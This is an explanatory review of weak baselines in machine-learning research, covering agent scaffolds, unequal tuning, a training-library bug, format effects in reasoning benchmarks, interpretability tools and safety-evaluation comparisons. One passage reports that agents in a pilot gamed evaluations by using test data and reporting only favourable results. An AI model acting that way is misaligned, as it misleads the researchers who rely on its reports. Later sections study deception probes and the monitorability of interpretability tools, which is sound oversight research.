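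The researchers then made the models do the work themselves and scored their records against the truth. Eight models that had been almost impossible to tell apart now ranged from 0 to 0.974, where 1 is perfect. Both changes were necessary. In a test with seven of the models, correcting the scoring alone left them exactly tied, because the scaffold had produced identical submissions for all of them. Some models scored 0 because they had trouble submitting their records. One had collected most of them but sent an empty file.

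Zhang and colleagues also ran three models on 15 τ-bench retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds. GPT-4o scored 0.667 with one scaffold and 0.400 with another. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one scaffold and came last with another. But the largest difference was only four tasks, and an identical rerun of one test changed the score by two tasks. These results suggest that scaffolds matter on τ-bench, but they are too noisy to show how much.

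*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study called HarnessTax, which found that the scaffold affected cost far more than success. The study's best combination succeeded in 97.8% of attempts at a sample of software problems, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise the score. The paper also describes a study that found planning made weaker models more accurate and stronger models cheaper to run. The value of the same scaffold can therefore change when a new model comes out.

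On harder tasks, scaffolds can still make a large difference. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Each agent had eight GPUs for 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, by 4.4%. When the researchers added written guidance on developing ideas, managing experiments and checking progress, the average improvement rose to 20.1% for Claude and 8.1% for Codex.

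The guidance added 9.7 points to Opus's average, more than the original 6-point gap between the two agents. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, so that gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, but mostly through routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates and enlarging networks. These gains help anyone who uses the models, and they suggest that many of the published results had room for more tuning. An automatic search over the same settings, with the same processors and time, would be a good baseline for measuring how much the agents' judgement contributed.

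Zhong and colleagues also had to prevent cheating. In a pilot on 12 tasks, agents gamed the evaluation on five, for example by using test data or reporting only favourable results. In the main study, the researchers kept the test data away from the agents, had other agents inspect each run, and found no cheating.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Unlike a benchmark score, a mathematical counterexample stands no matter what other methods could have found it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns sets of polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the polynomials stretch or shrink space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomials can always reverse the process.

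By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so the process can't be reversed.

The counterexample is stronger evidence of mathematical skill if a simple search would have struggled to find it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Although he based this on expert judgement rather than on running a search, it is good evidence against the possibility that a simple search would have been enough. It doesn't show how much credit belongs to the model, its scaffold or the people who used it.

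AlphaEvolve's improvements to mathematical bounds are still improvements, even where a $20 baseline can match them. But as Gideoni and colleagues point out, a discovery doesn't by itself show that the method behind it was good.

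## Why do weak baselines survive peer review, and what helps?

Weak baselines survive peer review largely because reviewers see a baseline's score but seldom see how the researchers got it. A low score may come from too little tuning or a software bug, and neither shows in a table of results. Researchers also have little reason to strengthen a method they hope to beat. Rerunning baselines and rescoring saved answers have exposed many such faults. Most proposed safeguards, such as checklists and requirements to report how much each method was tuned, are still largely untested.

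### Unequal tuning

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, and chance alone makes test scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The researchers run the baseline once, try 50 settings of their own method and report the best score. If the settings make no real difference and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on average. The new method then "wins" by

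2.25 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 points

without being any better. The lead shrinks if the baseline also gets several tries, but it takes equal numbers to remove it:

| Trials for the baseline | Average lead of a new method with 50 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 points |
| 5 | 0.54 points |
| 10 | 0.36 points |
| 50 | 0 |

Careful researchers choose their settings on validation data, which they keep separate from the training and test data. In this example the whole lead would disappear, because luck on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test. If some settings really are better than others, the share of the lead that remains equals the correlation between validation and test scores. If half of the variance in scores comes from real differences between settings and half from luck, the correlation is 0.5 and a lead of about 0.56 points remains. That gain is real, but the baseline might have gained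 as much from 50 trials of its own, so a fair comparison also requires giving both methods the same tuning budget.

Choosing settings on the test data may add less in practice than the example suggests. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, found released code that did this and repeated the procedure for three other models. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the procedure raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and by at most 0.91.

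Bad settings for the baseline can matter far more. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examines methods for teaching language models to solve mathematical problems. In the standard recipe, the model first learns to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then practises by reinforcement learning. Several newer methods mix the two stages.

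The paper introducing SRFT, a mixed method, compared it with a model fine-tuned at a tenth of the learning rate other groups used. When Limozin and colleagues reran that baseline, it averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. With the other groups' settings, it averaged 53.8. SRFT averaged 55.9, so its lead over fine-tuning fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### A bug that affected only the baseline

To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into pieces and adds up the adjustments computed from each. Starting in September 2024, one configuration of DeepSpeed, a widely used library, kept only the first piece's adjustments. It gave no error message, and the models still learned, but less well.

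LUFFY, another mixed method, was trained with different software from its fine-tuning baseline, which used the faulty configuration, so the bug lowered only the baseline's scores. A later paper copied its baseline scores from the LUFFY paper, which spread the error. Limozin and colleagues found that correcting the bug raised the baseline's average from 48.3 to 53.4, and correcting a second, smaller bug raised it to 54.0. A separate program gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the corrected figure is right.

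With the baseline fixed, the standard two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 on six math benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published mixed method. The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 43.7 to 21.5, though some of the mixed methods' scores there came from papers that used a simpler prompt. SRFT still led 62.5 to 59.9 on tests outside math. Limozin and colleagues also accept that mixed training might help after proper fine-tuning, which none of the original papers tested.

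No reviewer could have found this bug by reading a manuscript. Someone found it after training the same baseline with two programs and getting different results.

### Outdated and copied scores

Graph machine learning makes predictions from items and the links between them, such as research papers and their citations. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% reported a significantly lower score for at least one method than another paper had already published for it. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have moved the method at least halfway to the best known result on that dataset.

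The 67.1% probably overstates the problem. A paper counts if even one score in a long table is too low, and when neither paper reported how much its results varied, Ritzert treated any difference as significant. The software may also have matched results from different test conditions. Even if 50 groups ran the same baseline equally well, the highest score would be well above the average, and many of the other 49 would look too low. Counted by individual score instead of by paper, the rate was at most 29.6% on any dataset.

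The choice of dataset can also hide a weak comparison. Researchers still use Cornell, a small set of linked web pages. In 57.3% of papers, every graph method tested on it scored below the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the links.

Podstawski tested newer methods that add large language models to graph learning. The most competitive low-compute baseline predicts an item's category from the words in its text, then corrects the prediction using the known categories of linked items. After 50 tuning trials, with the best chosen on validation data, it scored a median of 2.3 points below the best language-model result on 24 tasks. The language-model methods were significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a significance test was possible, and significantly worse on one. On discussions from Reddit, they led by almost 11 points. Language models usually helped, but often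 by only a few points and with much more computation. The test was also hard on the baseline because it was compared with the best of several methods on each task.

Podstawski also found that, in the paper on a method called KCoT, all 32 baseline scores in one part of a table were identical to those in an older paper. The newer paper didn't appear to disclose this. Copying scores saves computation and does no harm when the test conditions match, but readers can't assume that they do. Two papers reported scores of 94.23% and 81.76% for a method called GraphGPT on the same dataset, with the same division into training and test data. Anyone who copies the lower score will find GraphGPT much easier to beat.

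In another case, a trivial baseline would have shown that something was wrong. Petkar and colleagues reported that models given only the text of papers in Cora, a citation dataset, identified their subjects with 28.7–29.7% accuracy, and concluded that the links alone were sufficient. Their released code took the texts from one file and the subjects from another that listed the papers in a different order, so most papers had the wrong label. Podstawski trained a simple text classifier on data mislabelled in this way, and it scored 29.1%. With the correct labels, it scored 80.9%. It isn't certain that the released code produced the published figures. But always guessing the most common subject scores 30.4%, so a text model at 29% had evidently learned nothing, and somebody should have inspected the data.

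### Understated starting scores

When researchers train an existing model further, the baseline is the same model before the extra training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the starting model's score was so far below official or standardised figures that nobody could tell how much the training had added. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was below what other researchers got when they measured the starting model properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu are the critics mentioned earlier who think the starting score in the random-reward experiments was too low.

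The starting scores could be low because the test program missed answers in an unexpected format, because the model was cut off before it finished, or because the prompt contained no worked examples. Training or a better prompt can fix these problems without improving the model's reasoning. But Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and didn't rerun the trained models. A better test set-up might have raised scores both before and after training, so their evidence makes the gains uncertain but doesn't show that they were zero.

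Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored a model's answers from before and after training. Many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a box, a piece of typesetting code common in mathematics. On one science question, the model answered "B" in an ordinary sentence before training and put "B" in a box afterwards. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only the box marked the first one wrong. Across 500 such questions, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training, while a program that reads either format measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same answers.

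Lyu repeated this for four models, comparing each before and after training on mathematics, using three multiple-choice tests of other subjects. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but only 4.0 points remained when one program read both formats. Format changes therefore accounted for 82% of the gain, or 77% when other language models read the answers. The answers came from Lyu's own prompts, so the figures don't correct any published score. For a larger pair with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from format. On mathematical problems, where both models in each pair already used the box, format had close to zero effect for programs that read only the box. This limits how far Lyu's result supports the 2025 criticism, which was mainly about mathematics.

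### How the researchers responded

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that training a small model on a single problem raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. They later revised the abstract to say that 8.6 points of this gain, less than a quarter, went beyond format correction. They added that format also explains a large part of the gain from training on the full set of problems.

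In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested whether format could explain their result. They rewarded models for being confident in their answers, whether or not these were right. As controls, they rewarded only the correct format, or rewarded answers at random. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score over five benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with either control and 57.7% with the confidence reward. Either control therefore produced about a third of the gain. The rest looks like a real effect of the method, although on four of the benchmarks the researchers trained and tested on the same questions (without using the answers).

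*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the team that ran the random-reward experiments, found that the model's starting score depended heavily on the prompt. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15.0 points. Using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised it by 19.4 points over the default prompt, close to the 21.4 points from random rewards. The paper reports that its main results hold across several prompts. Still, a gain that meaningless text can nearly match is weak evidence of what the training taught the model.

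### Why random rewards help some models

If contamination fully explained the gains from random rewards, those rewards shouldn't work on new problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models on problems they couldn't have seen, and only accurate rewards gave steady gains. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on artificially generated arithmetic problems, using saved versions of the OLMo-2 model.

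The gains depended on how far the model's original training had progressed. Mao and colleagues gave an earlier and a later version the same sample answers with the same random rewards. The later version improved by 4.5 points on average, and the earlier one by 0.6. The later version's best run out of 16 went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so reporting only that run would greatly exaggerate the effect. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random text. Some runs still improved greatly if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematical problem, but none did without it. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but seldom uses.

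The training algorithm may matter as well. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested algorithms on a choice between two equally good options. A standard method behaved as expected, but GRPO, the algorithm in the original experiments, favoured whichever option the model was already more likely to choose. That would help only a model that already had good habits. Mao and colleagues doubt that one algorithm is the whole explanation, because they saw a similar pattern with a different kind of training.

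Whichever account is right, Shao and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, now recommend using random rewards as a routine control and testing on several model families.

### Incentives

Search-engine research shows how long weak baselines can last when nobody gains from strengthening them. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered a decade of published results on shared collections of documents and queries. Dozens of papers had reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little sign that scores had risen over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the public evaluations that had first used the collections, and only a handful of experiments beat the best of those original systems.

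Ten years later, Jimmy Lin made the same complaint about neural networks for search in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019). Lin and colleagues then reviewed papers that had used one of the collections and found that the best results were about a decade old. Later in 2019, Lin published a recantation because new systems built on the language model BERT had clearly beaten strong baselines, though his complaint had been right about the earlier networks.

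Incentives could explain this history. A researcher who spends a week improving the baseline makes the new method look worse, and may have nothing to publish. Entrants in the Netflix Prize had the opposite incentive. But weak baselines could also persist because people don't know how good the old methods are, and nobody has separated the two causes.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

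Competitions with hidden tests have the best record. They give entrants a reason to use the best method, however old, and make it harder to choose settings on the test data. They can also test entries on data from a new source, as the sepsis competition did with a third hospital. Their main weakness is the scoring metric, which teams in the Virtual Cell Challenge learned to exploit. Publishing scores during a contest also lets teams gradually tune their entries to the test.

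Releasing the model's answers takes little work and has helped where researchers have tried it. With the answers available, Lyu could separate format from accuracy on an ordinary processor, without repeating any training. Chandak and colleagues had asked for researchers to release both the answers and the trained models. Training a baseline with a second, independent program takes more work, but it exposed the DeepSpeed bug.

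The evidence for shared leaderboards is mixed. Ritzert found fewer outdated baselines on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a maintained leaderboard, than on most older datasets, but the benchmark's users may simply be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues set up a public database of search results in 2009, and Lin was still finding weak baselines a decade later, so a leaderboard evidently doesn't help much unless reviewers consult it. Leaderboards can also mislead if they mix results from different conditions, as the two scores for GraphGPT show.

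Stating the tuning budget is still mainly a proposal. Podstawski recommends giving simple baselines the same tuning budget as the new method and reporting the number of runs and their spread, which would let readers do the arithmetic above themselves. But the number of trials doesn't show whether they covered sensible settings. SRFT's baseline would still have been weak after fifty trials if all the learning rates tried were too low.

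Support for checklists comes more from expert opinion than from experimental evidence. REFORMS, which 19 researchers from several fields published in 2024, has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning, including one about whether the baselines are appropriate. Its developers wrote it by consensus and didn't test whether it improves papers. Experience in medicine gives some reason to doubt that it does. The 2015 TRIPOD guideline came with advice to check whether predicted risks are accurate, but most of the studies from 2016 and 2017 that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed didn't report doing this. A checklist did help to repair CVE-Bench, but the people who wrote the checklist also did the repair.

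Automated baselines are the newest option. Ellington and colleagues showed that a language model can write a competitive baseline for many published tasks, at a cost a journal could afford. Nobody seems to have tried this during peer review. The hard part may be deciding what to do when the baseline ties with the submitted method. Reviewers would also have to check whether the automated baseline itself had failed, as it did on the finger-force task when the instructions were missing.

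## Do interpretability methods beat prompts, linear probes and random features?

Newer interpretability methods often lose to prompts and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, have scored only slightly better than versions with parts frozen at random values, though faulty metrics may explain some of that. Sparse autoencoders may still help find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is harder to test. On several tests, a language model that reads the original text does as well as or better than tools that describe a model's activity in words.

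### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in many of these studies, has 2,304 numbers in each list. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain information about a chosen concept, such as whether a statement is true. A researcher records the activations on texts with and without the concept, then fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high when the concept is present. A simpler method, difference-in-means, takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

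Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) on texts with the concept and (1, 1) on texts without it. The difference is (2, 0). A new text with activations of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0, or 5. This is above 4, the score of the midpoint between the two averages, so the method would flag the text as containing the concept.

A steering vector uses such a direction to change what the model writes. Adding (2, 0) turns (2.5, 4) into (4.5, 4), which should make the concept more prominent. Adding a larger multiple of the vector strengthens the effect but makes the model worse at following instructions.

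Both methods usually need labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a dictionary of features, each with its own direction:

activations ≈ amount₁ × direction₁ + amount₂ × direction₂ + …

An encoder computes how much of each direction to use, with nearly all the amounts required to be zero, and a decoder adds up the directions in those amounts. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. Another language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

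Alignment researchers want these tools because a model's output may be a poor guide to its reasoning. A probe might detect that a model is deceiving its user. A steering vector might control a model after a user has found a way around its instructions, and an SAE might reveal a harmful tendency that nobody thought to test for.

### Explanations of random networks

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values and found that some of these maps still looked plausible. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn randomly assigned labels. If it can, its success on a real task may reflect its capacity to memorise.

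*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. In a similar example from AI, the paper describes a simple probe that could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of the language model BERT, even though the model's weights were random. A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe can use that information. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network before believing a result.

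### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of SAEs with simpler methods. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that contained it, and the researchers added 72 that did not. To make the test harder, some test examples used a related word in a different sense.

The tests covered two skills, detection and steering. Detection means recognising whether a text contains a given concept, and it is scored by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5. Steering means getting the model to include the concept while still answering an unrelated request. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets 0.

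| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the researchers' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

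The word-count baseline uses no information from inside the model, yet it achieves 94% of the best method's improvement over guessing, (0.914 − 0.5) / (0.942 − 0.5). Most of the performance on this detection test therefore requires no interpretability. SAE features chosen by their labels achieve only 44% of that improvement, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own list of labels, which should have helped them.

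The automatic labels are probably much of the problem. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature using the training examples instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE had features that tracked the concepts, but the labels often pointed to the wrong ones. Choosing features that were better at detection didn't improve steering. The linear probe, likewise, was among the best methods at detection but worse than the SAE at steering.

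Prompting is a hard baseline for steering methods to beat because developers train models to follow instructions. It is still the right baseline when the goal is just to make a model mention a topic such as baseball. For safety, it may matter more which method still works when a user tries to defeat it. AxBench's steering test didn't measure this because it used ordinary requests.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix the labels on SAE features. They ran Stack Exchange posts through a Gemma model and matched SAE features to the tags users had given the posts. With these labels, SAE steering on several of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

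This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. The researchers kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved with them too.

### SAE features as inputs to a probe

A probe can also take SAE features as inputs instead of raw activations. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this makes probes more accurate and found no consistent improvement over probes without an SAE.

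Part of the apparent advantage of SAE probes came from a weak baseline. One study that favoured SAEs compared SAE classifiers with baselines that used only the activations at the last token of the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could draw on the whole text, the advantage of SAE probes that also did so shrank. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, contrasts these two 2025 studies and notes that the baselines may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways.

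The survey found a larger gap in steering a model into a chosen language, where difference-in-means scored 84.5 and an SAE version of the same method scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of prompt can matter just as much. In one study of sentiment, an SAE-based method added 37 points with one prompt and 3 with another.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in March 2025, and made SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described a broader shift towards work that researchers can test on today's models in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

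### SAEs with random parts

These comparisons don't show whether an SAE's training found meaningful features. To test that, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. The SAE learns the directions and the activation thresholds.
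- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. Half of the passages did, so guessing scores 0.5. The probing test measured how well the single best feature could identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The editing test measured whether changing features could alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

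The headline comparison is very close: 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But it uses the best control for each measure, and no single control did that well on all of them. These are the results for one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
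| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

(Variance explained measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations.)

Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training usually helped, though often only slightly. Random features can do well at probing because, among tens of thousands, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

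The soft-frozen decoder, the control that came closest on interpretability and editing, is also the least random. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 fixes 64% of a direction's squared length (0.8²) and lets training change up to 36%. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lets training change only about 10%. The probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. These losses are modest, so the freedom to adjust the directions explains only part of the control's success.

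### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, one of these three, found three of the 3,200. The fourth SAE, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every input, while BatchTopK divides a total across a batch of inputs. The researchers think the stricter limit left TopK fewer other ways to rebuild the activations.

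In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

TopK's success may depend on knowing how many features should be active. In another artificial test, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with a limit of 20 active features and 23.4% with a limit of 50. Nobody knows the right limit for a real model. On Gemma's activations, TopK SAEs with frozen parts were again competitive with the fully trained version.

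### When the metric is at fault

A random control may score high because the metric is faulty, as happened in some tests of gene-perturbation models. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found such a fault in variance explained. In some models, a few activations are so large that a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, its share is about 99.9%, so a trivial baseline that reproduced only this direction would explain that much. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96%, but they missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. This gave them a normalised score of 67%, on a scale where the trivial baseline scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

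The same direction distorted rankings of which features matter most. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of an SAE's 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this made the most important features far more reliable, and between 73% and 99.5% of them had a match in another SAE trained on the same model. Across whole dictionaries, however, still only 44–68% of features had a match.

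Probes can also mislead by detecting information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in a Gemma model told to answer deceptively. They used an SAE to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%.

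Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. Nearly all the changes were from "true" to "false", whatever the right answer was, so they didn't make the model more honest. This is one probe on one model, but it shows how an SAE can help check another method and how a random control makes the result easier to interpret.

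### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

The main argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody has thought to label. An auditor who suspects deception can collect examples of it and train a probe, but can't do that for a problem nobody has imagined. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying direct steering before training an SAE. They consider an SAE more worthwhile when researchers can reuse one set of features to explore many questions.

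AxBench and the probing studies provide little evidence about using SAEs for discovery, because each started from a known concept. Discovery still needs a baseline, since an auditor could also find surprising behaviour by reading many of the model's answers or asking another language model to read them. An SAE would have to find problems that those methods miss, or find the same problems with less work. Its automatic labels would also have to be accurate, and the AxBench results give reason to doubt that.

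### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer tools use a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, without a dictionary of features. Researchers have begun to compare these tools with a model that reads only the input, which usually does at least as well.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions about the subject of a text, such as which currency a country uses. The methods had to answer from a model's activations. The baseline was the same kind of model, given the original text and the question but no activations.

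| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

(The scores are the average share of correct answers on six kinds of question.)

A tool could therefore do well by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that this was possible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text. An ordinary language model answering from the reconstruction did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. They then tested cases where the describing model knew facts that the model under study did not. The describing model often answered from its own knowledge, which would mislead anyone trying to find out what the model under study knew.

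Their results don't show that such tools can never reveal anything new, because the questions didn't require information from inside the model. In a more suitable test, researchers train a model on a secret word that never appears in its outputs, then ask an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) to name the word. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that the oracle doesn't indicate how confident it is. When it had to write its own answer, the best guide to its confidence was how often it gave the same answer in 20 attempts.

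*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced another tool from Anthropic. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the company has used the tool in safety tests before releasing new models.

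An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. Suppose the first model always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the second had learned to swap them back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the description would mislead a human reader about which animal was meant. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this.

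Denamganaï also tested the descriptions on two models, using about 95 conversations for each. A language model judge had to pick out a true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in only one or two claims. Scores were normalised so that 0% was the result for a judge given mismatched evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. Judges given the autoencoder's descriptions scored 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B, while those given the transcript scored 92–100%. An activation oracle did little better than the descriptions, at 19%.

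The transcript is bound to do well here, because it shows which account is true. It can't show whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which is a harder question. Denamganaï tested this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them recovered little of this information.

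The probe had an advantage because someone had specified what it should detect. Still, the main reason to want a tool that works without such instruction is to reveal hidden influences like this one, and on this test the tool failed to reveal one that was present. Both models were much smaller than the leading ones, so the descriptions may be more informative for larger models.

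## What should a safety or capability evaluation be compared with?

The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that a model helps people do something dangerous, researchers need a control group with access only to the internet. To show that a model matches experts, they need results from experts who did the same task under known conditions. Companies and governments use such claims to decide whether to release a model, so a missing comparison can lead to a bad decision.

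| Claim | Comparison it needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps people do dangerous things | People with ordinary internet access | The model gets credit for what people could have done anyway |
| The model matches experts | People given the same task, with enough time and suitable tools | A rushed or unqualified group makes the model look expert |
| The model is inclined to misbehave | The same scenario without the temptation | Carelessness looks like bad intent |
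| This detector catches deception | A classifier that reads only the text, at a fixed false-alarm rate | Nearly all the alarms may be false |
| This model is safer | Earlier models, and general capability | A more capable model looks better behaved |

### People with only the internet

Uplift is how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use leading language models, with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

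Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% managed one of those tasks, growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. The 69% would look alarming without a control group, but the 14-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial doesn't prove that the models were no help. Far fewer people finished than forecasters had expected, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from a reduction (0.74) to a more than twofold increase (2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

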